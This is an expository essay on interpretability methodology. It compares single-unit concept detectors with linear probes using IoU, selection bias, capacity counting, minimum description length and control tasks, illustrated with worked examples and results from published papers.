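Suppose a set of photographs contains 100 dog pixels. A single unit marks 60 of them, plus 20 non-dog pixels. A combination marks 80 of them, plus 40 non-dog pixels. The IoUs are 60/120 = 0.50 and 80/140 = 0.57, a gap of 0.07. If we add photographs without dogs and the single unit marks 180 pixels there, its IoU falls to 60/300 = 0.20. If the combination marks 60 pixels there, it scores 80/200 = 0.40 and the gap grows to 0.20. If it marks 300, it scores 80/440 = 0.18, which is lower than the single unit's score.

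A probe trained only on photographs with dogs can't learn what to reject in photographs without them. Photographs without dogs should therefore be in its training set as well as the test set. The images used to tune the single unit's threshold should include them too, because a looser threshold causes more false alarms. As in *Network Dissection*, images with no labels from the concept's category should be left out.

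### Choosing and scoring on separate images

The highest score among many units tends to overstate that unit's accuracy. Suppose none of a layer's 256 units carries any information about dogs, so each is right half the time on a balanced test. On 100 images, their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points (0.5 divided by the square root of 100). The highest of 256 independent scores lies about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so the best unit appears 64% accurate. With 1,000 images it would appear about 54% accurate, and with 20 images about 81%. In a layer of 4,096 units, the highest score lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, which gives 68% on 100 images.

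Units in a real layer are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Tuning makes it larger, because trying eight thresholds and two directions for each of 256 candidates produces 4,096, although many of these will have nearly the same mask.

*Net2Vec* avoids the problem by using separate validation images, but *Network Dissection* has no such split. Comparing its published single-unit IoUs with a new probe's held-out score therefore favors the single units. Scoring both on their training images would usually favor the probe, because fitting hundreds of weights raises a training score more than tuning a threshold does.

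When images are scarce, the wrong unit can be selected even with a split. If luck can add 30 points to a score on 20 training images, a useless unit can easily beat one that is right 70% of the time. Its held-out score will correctly be poor, but the better unit will have been missed. Repeating the whole procedure on several random splits shows whether the same unit is selected each time. The splits should divide images rather than pixels, because neighbouring pixels of one dog are nearly the same example. Any other choice, such as the number of training passes, must also be made on images that play no part in the final score.

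### One filter, 16 filters and all filters under the same mask rule

The 2025 version of *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, by Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, contains one of the broadest comparisons so far. It covers 19 concepts (people, vehicles and animals), using 3,212 outlines in 2,382 images from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. Three of the six networks are convolutional: the classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, and the object detector YOLOv5. The classifiers ViT and SWIN are transformers, and DETR is a transformer on top of a convolutional network. A transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers. Arranging these lists by patch position turns each entry into a map, so the entry can be treated as a filter.

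Each cell gives the average IoU for one filter, 16 filters and all filters. "One filter" is their version of *Network Dissection*, and "all filters" is their version of *Net2Vec*.

| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.18 / 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 0.37 / 0.50 | 0.22 / 0.29 / 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.15 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.21 / 0.28 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.32 / 0.48 |
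| EfficientNet | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.31 / 0.53 |
| DETR | 0.18 / 0.21 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.33 / 0.56 | 0.22 / 0.28 / 0.59 |
| ViT | 0.22 / 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.20 / 0.21 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.24 / 0.52 |
| SWIN | no result | 0.19 / 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.54 |

The full combination outscores the single filter in all 17 cases, by 0.14 to 0.37, in both transformers and convolutional networks. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that looking for a concept in a single filter is an oversimplification.

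For fairness, they made every mask by the same rule, marking the positions where the filter's activation or the combination's weighted sum is above zero. This still doesn't put the two on equal terms, because training sets the combination's weights so that zero is a sensible cutoff, and nothing similar is done for the single filter. Even a weak activation of the filter therefore counts. In *Net2Vec* the threshold could be too tight for the single unit, and here it is probably too loose.

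The rule, rather than the filters, seems to determine the single-filter scores. They stay between 0.15 and 0.25 in every network and layer, while the scores for all filters combined range from 0.33 to 0.59. A mask that covers the whole image has an IoU equal to the concept's share of the image, so it would score 0.20 for an object that fills a fifth of the image, about the same as a single filter. Without that baseline, it is hard to know whether a score of 0.20 reflects any detection.

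The 16-filter results have a different problem, which is that the weights were apparently not retrained for 16 filters. Mikriukov and colleagues took the weights of the full combination and set all but the top 16 to zero, and they describe no retraining. The remaining weights had been part of a sum over hundreds of filters, so they may not suit 16 filters alone. In ViT's middle layer, 16 filters scored 0.19 and one filter scored 0.22, although a well-trained probe on 16 filters should rarely score below a single filter. The drop in DETR's last layer from 0.59 with the full combination to 0.28 with 16 filters therefore doesn't show that its concepts need more than 16 filters.

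The paper also doesn't report how the single filter was chosen, or whether the filter and the combinations were scored on held-out images. Every outline comes from an image that contains the concept, so the scores don't count false alarms in images without it.

The gap is sometimes much smaller than average. For the concept "people" in MobileNetV3's deep layer, one filter scored 0.34, a combination of 16 filters scored 0.32, and a combination of all filters scored 0.41. A cutoff at zero may suit that single filter. Tuning the cutoff for every filter would show whether others also score close to the combinations.

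## How much a probe gains from extra weights alone

Even when the probe and the single unit both have tuned thresholds and use the same images, the probe has more parameters to fit. A linear probe on a layer of 256 units has 257, counting its constant, while a single unit has only a threshold and a direction. Part of the score gap could come from the extra parameters alone.

The standard measure of this freedom is capacity, the number of different labellings of the same images that a family of probes can fit perfectly. This number gets very large, so it is easier to give its base-2 logarithm, in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of labellings.

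### Counting labellings

Picking one unit out of 256 takes log₂(256) = 8 bits. Picking a set of 8 takes about 48.5 bits, not counting the probe's weights, because there are about 410 trillion such sets.

If each of n images either shows a dog or doesn't, there are 2ⁿ possible labellings, or 1,048,576 for 20 images. Thresholding a single unit's activation can produce at most 2n of them. When the images are sorted by activation, the threshold can go in any of n + 1 places, and either the images above it or those below can be labelled as dogs. That makes 2n + 2 options, but "all dogs" and "no dogs" each come up twice. Choosing any one of K units therefore gives at most 2nK labellings. For 256 units and 20 images that is 10,240, about 1% of the total.

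A dense probe can usually produce all of them. This follows from a theorem that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. Take n points in d dimensions, in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

Orhan (2014) proves the formula in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* by adding the points one at a time. If a boundary that fits the existing labels can pass through the new point, a tiny shift can put that point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through the new point removes one dimension, so C(n, d−1) of the C(n, d) old labellings yield two. This gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating the step gives the formula.

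The probe's constant counts as a weight on one more activation that always equals 1. A probe on two units then has d = 3, and for four images the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four images lie at the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

For 256 units, d is 257, so the probe can fit every labelling of up to 257 images and exactly half of all labellings of 514. The share falls from 99.9% for 450 images to 0.02% for 600. The table compares capacities in bits. All the figures are upper limits, and no probe can exceed one bit per image.

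| Probe | 20 images | 257 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 units, any threshold and direction | 13.3 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Best 8 of 256 units, any weights and constant | 20 | 98 | 114 |
| All 256 units, any weights and constant | 20 | 257 | 817 |

*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that a probe can separate fewer labellings when activations are not in general position, and real activations may not be. If 56 of the 256 units were exact copies of others, the probe would effectively have only 200. The segmentation probe in *Net2Vec* is an extreme case, because its only input is whether each unit is in its top 0.5% of activations. An average of only 1.3 of the 256 units reach that level at each image position. Many positions must have none, and the probe has to give all of those the same output. It can therefore memorise much less than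 its number of weights suggests.

### Memorising images and assembling a concept

If 200 photographs are labelled by coin toss, a dense probe can get all 200 right, but it will get only about half right on new photographs labelled the same way. The effect shrinks slowly as images are added. By a rough calculation, a least-squares fit with 257 adjustable numbers gets about 72% of 1,000 coin-toss labels right, and 56% of 10,000. With real labels, weights that fit chance patterns in the training images add noise to the probe's predictions on new ones, so memorising lowers the held-out score or, at best, leaves it unchanged.

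A probe can raise its score on held-out images by assembling a concept from simpler ones. The imaginary zebra probe, which combines units for stripes and thin legs, also works on new photographs of zebras, even if the network itself never combines those units. Testing on held-out images therefore rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the network or the probe assembled the concept.

This assumes that the held-out images are new. If the test set contains near-duplicates of training images, memorising the training images will raise the probe's score. In language, this problem is hard to avoid because most words in a test sentence also occur in the training sentences.

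Training set size affects the gap between the probe and the best single unit differently depending on whether other units also carry information about the concept. For example, a layer might have 256 units with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One unit averages 2 higher on images of dogs than on other images, so the best threshold on it gives 84% accuracy. The other 255 units carry no information about dogs in one version of the layer, while in a second version 20 of them average 0.5 higher on images of dogs. The probe weights each unit by the difference between its averages on training images with and without dogs. The table shows approximately how far the probe's held-out accuracy is above or below 84%.

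| Training images | Gap if one unit has all the information | Gap if 20 weaker units add some |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −24 points | −12 points |
| 100 | −14 points | +1 point |
| 1,000 | −3 points | +8 points |
| 10,000 | 0 points | +9 points |

When one unit has all the information, extra weights only hurt the dense probe's performance on held-out images. Its advantage over the single unit is then negative, but rises towards zero as the number of training images grows. When other units add information, the advantage becomes positive with more training images and then levels off. Measured on the training images themselves, the dense probe's advantage is instead largest when there are few images.

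One can draw such a curve for a real concept by training on random subsets of, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images and using the same test images each time. Most concepts in Broden have too few images for the curve to flatten, so a dense probe's gap may still be rising when all the images have been used, in which case the measured gap is too small.

A curve that levels off above zero shows that several units together hold information about dogs that the best unit lacks. But joint coding, redundancy, context and assembly by the probe can all produce the same curve.

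### Putting a price on complexity

Minimum description length combines a probe's capacity and accuracy into one number, the total bits needed to send someone the labels. The better the probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits they need, but describing the probe takes bits too.

The earlier table gives a crude version. Suppose a single unit gets 85% of 1,000 training labels right. Identifying its labelling takes 19 bits and listing its errors takes about 610, for a total of 629. A dense probe that gets 98% right needs only 141 bits for its errors but up to 817 for its labelling. Its total of up to 958 bits is only slightly below the 1,000 needed to send the labels without a probe. This method overstates the dense probe's total because it gives every labelling the probe could fit an equally long code, however odd the labelling.

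*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses better codes, the simpler of which is the online code. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob.

1. Alice sends the first few labels without a probe. With two possible labels, each costs 1 bit.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting weights, on the labels sent so far.
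3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block of labels. If the probe gives the true label a probability of p, the label costs −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

Alice never sends any weights, because Bob can train an identical probe on the labels he has already received. The probe's complexity still adds to the total code length, because a probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step.

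A nonlinear probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each predicted parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 97.5% accuracy from the first layer above the word embeddings in ELMo, an early language model. On the same layer, a probe of the same design reached 91.9% on a control task that gives each word a random but fixed label. It could learn these labels because words from the training sentences recur in the test sentences.

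The corresponding code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits with the variational code, in which Alice sends the weights, but only as precisely as the predictions require. The online code gave similar lengths of 96 and 515 kilobits. It is also easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe, while the variational code depends strongly on a prior assumption about which weights are likely, according to *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

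The contrast between similar accuracies and very different code lengths slightly overstates the method's advantage. An accuracy of 91.9% means more than three times as many errors as 97.5%, so accuracy had already separated the two tasks. The word embeddings are a better test, because the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the variational code for the random labels was longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Voita and Titov also tried ten probe designs on these embeddings. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

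### Comparing a unit and a combination in bits

The same procedure works for a single unit and a combination, as long as both use the same images in the same order and the same blocks. At each step, the single-unit probe picks its unit again, using only the labels already sent, and fits a weight and a constant to give probabilities. A wrong choice of unit early on then adds to its code length, as it should.

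In the following invented example, the single unit learns quickly but stops improving, while the combination learns more slowly at first but ends up better. For simplicity, each probe gives the true label the same probability for every image in a block.

| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Single unit: probability | Single unit: bits | Combination: probability | Combination: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
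| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 0.55 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.80 | 5.2 | 0.65 | 9.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.80 | 10.3 | 0.75 | 13.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.80 | 20.6 | 0.85 | 15.0 |
| 128 | 128 | 0.80 | 41.2 | 0.90 | 19.5 |
| Total | 256 | | 86.6 | | 72.6 |

For the first 64 images the single unit has the shorter code, at 25 bits against 38. For all 256 the combination does.

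*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) separates the bits needed for learning from the bits due to remaining errors. It subtracts from the online code length the number of bits the final probe would need to encode the same number of new labels. If the probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90 hold on new images, learning takes 86.6 − 256 × 0.322 = 4.2 bits for the single unit and 72.6 − 256 × 0.152 = 33.7 bits for the combination. The combination takes 29.5 more bits to learn but saves 0.17 bits per image, so its total code becomes shorter after about 174 images.

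The difference between the online code length and the final probe's code length depends on which images are used to measure the final probe. Suppose a dense probe memorises 200 coin-toss labels but stays close to 50% accuracy on new images. The online code takes about 200 bits, because no label helps predict the next. The final probe would need almost no bits for the labels it has memorised, but 200 for as many new ones. The difference is therefore about 200 bits on training images and about zero on new ones. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the training version to measure how complex a trained network is. In its experiments on small photographs, this measure correlated above 0.9 with how much worse a network did on new images. For a score gap, the version with new images is more useful, because it counts only what the probe has learned that also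 applies to new images.

The result also depends on how many labels are sent. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, compared three ways of representing handwritten digits. With 60 images, the shortest code came from an autoencoder, a network that had learned to compress and reconstruct the digits. With 31,936 images, the autoencoder's code was more than twice as long as that of a network trained on photographs of objects. They suggest instead setting a target loss and measuring how many examples a probe needs to reach it. A probe on the photograph network needed 3,395 examples, while one on the autoencoder had not reached the target with all 31,936. A probe on a single unit may never reach a demanding target, and that is worth reporting.

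Two problems can distort the comparison. A dense probe fits its first few images perfectly and may then assign probabilities near 0 or 1 to the labels of the next ones. A true label that is given a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits to the total, so without a penalty on large weights the dense probe can score far worse than necessary. The order of the images also affects the total, so it is best to average over several shuffles.

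A short code still doesn't mean that the network itself uses the combination. Memorising makes the code much longer, but a probe can assemble a concept from two or three good features while adding very little to its length. The zebra probe, for example, needs only two units with roughly equal weights, which it could learn from a few dozen photographs.

### Simple probes against powerful ones

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can build, even if it is complex. In their view, the purpose of probing is to measure mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Any actual probe can only underestimate this amount, so a more accurate probe gives a better estimate. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation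 contains the structure or the probe has learned the task, because researchers find out what the activations contain by training a probe to learn the task from them.

They acknowledge an awkward consequence of the argument. If a network gives every sentence different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Processing data can't add information about a label, and none is lost here because one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. Likewise, a powerful enough probe would find the dogs in any layer where no two photographs produce the same activations, just as it would in Schwalbe and colleagues' example of a network that passes its input on unchanged.

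Researchers usually justify limiting or penalizing a probe's capacity by saying that they want to know how easily information can be extracted. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which contains the enemy's full plan but is little help to anyone who can't break the cipher.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write a probe's expected loss as

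loss = uncertainty about the label − mutual information + the probe's own error,

where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well. If every layer contains the same information, as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument, only the last term can differ between layers, and it depends on how easily the probe learns from each.

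Pimentel and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared BERT, a language model that takes the whole sentence into account, with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's lists. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages, because the probes had too little data to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues concede that ease of extraction needs a proper definition, and they recommend that future work pursue it. According to Belinkov, the same group asked researchers in a later paper to report how accuracy changes as probes become more complex.

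Too much flexibility can also mislead methods that intervene on a network's internal states. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study a method that matches these states to the steps of a simple algorithm, then tests the match by swapping states and observing the output. They prove that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they got a perfect match with a language model whose weights were random. Intervening on internal states is therefore no safeguard if the function that determines what to change has unlimited capacity. They see no principled way to balance the function's complexity against its accuracy once it is allowed to be nonlinear.

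Linear probes remain a good choice for measuring score gaps because the next layer of a network also begins by computing weighted sums of the units before it. A linear probe therefore finds roughly what that layer could compute in a single step, while a probe with hidden layers can find things that the network would need several more layers to compute. Restricting the probe to be linear is still a loose limit, because 257 adjustable numbers allow vastly more sums than the next layer computes.

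## Using control tasks to measure what the probe can learn by itself

Counting labellings gives only an upper limit on what a probe could fit. A control task measures more directly how much of an actual score comes from the probe's own learning. Researchers train the same probe again on the same activations, using labels that the network can't have learned, and compare the two scores.

### Random labels for recurring words

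*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* introduced the method for language models, where a common test is to predict each word's part of speech from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. They draw each tag about as often as it occurs in real text, so guessing the most common tag works about equally well on the real task and the control task.

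The language model can't have learned these tags, because they have nothing to do with the text it was trained on. The probe can learn them by identifying each word from the activations and memorising its tag. Most test words also occur in the probe's training data, and the probe's highest possible score is the share that do, plus lucky guesses on the rest. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real tags minus its score on the random ones.

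The table shows Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer above ELMo's word embeddings. The sentences come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-labelled grammar. The last two columns give the selectivity after a change to the probe.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | With dropout | With a bottleneck of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
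| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The small gain on real tags may therefore come from the probe's greater flexibility rather than from extra information in ELMo's representations.

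The bottleneck cuts each hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10. In the linear probe, it forces all 45 tag scores to depend on the same 10 weighted sums. Accuracy on the real tags fell by at most 0.2 points, so most of the original capacity was unnecessary. A penalty on large weights also raised selectivity, as did training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832. Training on fewer sentences lowers accuracy more on the random task because the probe has to learn each word's tag separately, whereas real tags follow patterns that cover many words.

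Dropout switches off a random part of the probe at each training step. It was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it lowered the selectivity of both probes with hidden layers. Researchers mostly use dropout to stop a model from doing better on training data than on test data. It may not discourage memorising here, because the memorised tags are also correct in the test sentences.

The probe with one hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", although the Treebank counts it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden-layer probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and then combined them, much as the imaginary zebra probe combined stripes and thin legs.

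They also tested how well a probe finds each word's parent in the grammar of the sentence, such as the verb that a noun belongs to. The control task randomly assigns each vocabulary word one of three rules, so that it always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. The three pointing rules may be easier to learn than English syntax, so this result doesn't mean that ELMo contains no grammar. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same pair of tasks.

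Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare two layers of ELMo. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, so the first seems to represent parts of speech slightly better. But the probe's selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). This may be because the first layer is closer to the word embeddings, which makes it easier for the probe to recognise individual words and memorise their tags. Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says the reversal doesn't confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

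### Why shuffling image labels is not enough

Words recur, but a photograph usually appears only once. If every photograph gets its own random label, as in the coin-toss example, a probe with one weight and a probe with a million will both score about 50% on new photographs. Selectivity is then the score on the real task minus chance, so it doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

Researchers nevertheless use shuffled labels for that purpose. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. On the image features of one of them, LLaVA-NEXT, a probe named objects with 97.3% accuracy and counted up to four of them with 94.4% accuracy. With shuffled labels, the scores fell to 10.4% for naming and 23.8% for counting, where random guessing among four counts gives 25%. Chandhok and colleagues take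 these low scores as support for their probes, but a far more powerful probe should have scored just as low.

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, gave each of 191 multiple-choice questions a random answer from A to D. They regard the result as a limit on what their probe could achieve through capacity alone, although no question appears in both training and test. Their control also shows why label frequencies matter. The random answers are spread evenly, so guessing gets about 25% of them right. The real answers are A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always answering A is right 37% of the time. Their lowest-scoring probe on the state from which the model produces its answer reached 48.7%, which is 24 points above random guessing but only 12 above always answering A.

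A shuffle that keeps the real label frequencies can detect this problem. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) trained probes to read answers from the activations of six language models, and counted a probe as right if the correct answer was among its ten highest-scoring candidates. On naming an object's colour, the probes scored 0.82 to 0.88, but control probes trained on shuffled answers scored 0.88 to 0.99, because there are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them without any information about the object. Requiring the real score to exceed the control by at least 0.05 removed all six false positives.

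In one of the six models, the real probe scored 0.824 and the control 0.882. Only 17 of the task's 85 objects were used for testing, so the difference is about one object. The result doesn't show that the activations lack colour information, because where the control reaches 0.99, even a perfect probe could beat it by only 0.01 and would fail the requirement. Counting only the top guess would leave more room for a difference. Naming a word's first letter has more possible answers, and on that task the best probe on one model scored 0.912 and its control 0.346. That control score is also close to chance, since ten guesses among 26 letters would include the right one 38% of the time.

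Shuffling is still worth doing because a score clearly above the guessing rate points to a mistake in the procedure. The training and test sets may share photographs, or pixels from one photograph may be split between them. The researcher may also have used the test images to pick the best unit. To catch these mistakes, the shuffled run has to repeat every step, including the search for the best unit. Near-duplicate photographs should share one random label, because otherwise memorising one doesn't help with the other, and the shuffled score won't reveal the overlap.

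### Building a false concept from object classes

An image control that measures capacity needs something that recurs across photographs as words recur across sentences. Object classes do. One can build a false concept such as "bus, pillow or waterfall" and ask the probe to detect it in new photographs. No network has a reason to treat these three as one thing, but a probe can learn to. For comparison with "dog", the procedure could be:

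1. Leave out dogs, parts of dogs, other animals and any class with too few images.
2. Draw classes at random until the images that contain at least one of them match the dog images in number and in the average area covered. Reject draws that don't match closely.
3. Label an image or pixel positive if it shows any of the drawn classes. Use as many training and test images as for "dog", with every drawn class in both sets.
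4. Repeat the whole comparison on these labels. Search all units again, tune the threshold again and train a new combination.
5. Do this for 20 or more draws and report the average and the spread.

Matching the area matters because IoU depends on how much of the image a concept covers, especially if units have a fixed threshold. The new search in step 4 matters because the best dog unit will usually detect buses, pillows and waterfalls poorly. Reusing the dog unit would lower the single unit's control score and make it look more selective than it is.

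Let C be the combination score and U the single-unit score. The difference in selectivity is

(C_real − C_control) − (U_real − U_control) = (C_real − U_real) − (C_control − U_control).

The right-hand side is the score gap for the real concept minus the score gap for the false one. Suppose the combination has an IoU of 0.45 for "dog" and 0.28 for the false concept, and the best single units have 0.30 and 0.18. The selectivities are 0.17 and 0.12, so the difference is 0.05. The score gaps are 0.15 for "dog" and 0.10 for the false concept, which also differ by 0.05.

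A union of unrelated classes favours combinations by construction, so we can't conclude that 0.10 of the dog gap comes from the probe's flexibility and only 0.05 from the way the network encodes dogs. Suppose the network has a separate perfect unit for each of buses, pillows and waterfalls, and each class covers the same number of pixels. Any one unit then has an IoU of 1/3 for the false concept that combines them, while a combination of units can merge all three masks and reach 1, so the control gap is 0.67. With k such classes the gap is 1 − 1/k, so it depends largely on the number of classes in the union. Subtracting 0.67 from a dog gap of 0.15 gives −0.52, and the result would be the same if the network did encode dogs jointly.

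This is less of a problem in the language version, because a real part of speech, like a random tag, covers many words. For the same reason, the image control works better for broad concepts. If the labels define "furniture" as chairs, tables, sofas, beds and cabinets, five random classes make a reasonable comparison. For a narrow concept such as "zebra", the control mainly measures how well a probe can join separate classes, while the real task is to find where features such as stripes and thin legs occur together.

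A negative difference in selectivity for a narrow concept therefore means little. A positive difference is more informative because the control favours combinations, but only if the combination also scores well on the false concept. With too few images per class, both control scores, and so the gap between them, can be close to zero. The difference in selectivity is then about the same as the ordinary score gap.

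The control is fairer for comparing two combinations, such as a probe on 16 units and one on all 256, because both can form unions. If the larger probe gains 0.08 on "dog" and 0.09 on the false concept, its extra 240 weights help at least as much with a concept that the network has no reason to encode. This comparison is also closer to the original use of control tasks, which was to choose between probes.

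### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that random tags make the task unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A lookup table with no learned weights would solve the control task about as well as possible by returning each word's tag from training, and the most common tag for any new word.

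But the probe receives activations, not the word itself, so it has to recognise the word from them before it can use such a table. The control measures how well it can do both, and for that purpose the task needn't resemble language. The objection does count against treating selectivity as the part of the real score that comes from the network, because the real and control tasks can differ in difficulty for other reasons. The false image concept has the same weakness.

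They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, when people have to memorise words to know a language. Memorising does no harm when a probe is used to measure how much the activations reveal about a label, but explaining a score gap requires knowing whether the gap comes from the network or the probe. Pimentel and colleagues see even the "Systems" errors as a reason to prefer more accurate probes, since these make fewer mistakes overall.

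Control functions are a proposed alternative to control tasks. They keep the real labels but remove information from the activations. For example, a control function can replace a word's activations, which depend on the sentence, with a fixed list of numbers for that word. The resulting rise in the probe's loss estimates how much the sentence context contributed.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that the two methods are nearly equivalent if both use the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. If one applies their formula for a probe's loss to both tasks, subtracting the loss on real labels from the loss on control labels gives

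I_real − I_control + (E_control − E_real) + a constant,

where I is the mutual information between activations and labels and E is the probe's error. For a control function, the same subtraction gives I_real − I_reduced + (E_reduced − E_real), where "reduced" refers to the activations with information removed. If I_control and I_reduced are both zero, each method measures I_real apart from a difference between two probe errors.

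However, when each word has a fixed random tag, I_control is far from zero, because the label can be worked out from the activations by recognising the word and knowing which tag was assigned to it. Otherwise, the 92.8% score on random tags would be impossible. The assumption holds when every image gets its own random label, but such a control can't measure capacity.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the equivalence with over 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish. They ranked the settings by selectivity in accuracy and by Pimentel and colleagues' measure, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as close agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one method gave similarly low correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But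 the low correlations seem to show that all these measures rank probes quite differently, so it is best to choose a measure before seeing the results.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise a stronger objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared ordinary probes with prompting, where they train a short sequence of artificial input tokens so that the language model GPT-2 itself gives the part of speech. They repeated every test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

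| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the model with random weights, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues conclude that a control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. A trained model makes words easier to recognise, which also makes random tags easier to learn.

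In images too, a layer with good units for buses, pillows and waterfalls makes the false concept "bus, pillow or waterfall" easier to detect, so a high control score may come from a good layer and not from a flexible probe. The false concept may be much easier to assemble in one layer than in another, so this matters more when comparing score gaps between layers, such as AlexNet's conv1 and conv5, than when comparing a single unit with a combination from the same layer.

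### Designing a control for a suspected shortcut

A control can also test for one particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the activations at each position in the written reasoning and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the activations alone whether inserting them would lead to the right answer.

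The shortcut they suspected was position. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by working out where in the text they came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes:

- For the origin control, every position has one random label, the same for all questions. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the position.
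- For the within-position control, they shuffle the real labels among activations from the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed becomes random.

They report AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
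| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes could recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that this would have helped them only slightly with the real labels, so position explains little of their success. But the controls test only for position. Activations from easy questions might lead to the right answer more often at every position, and a probe that recognised easy questions would still pass both controls.

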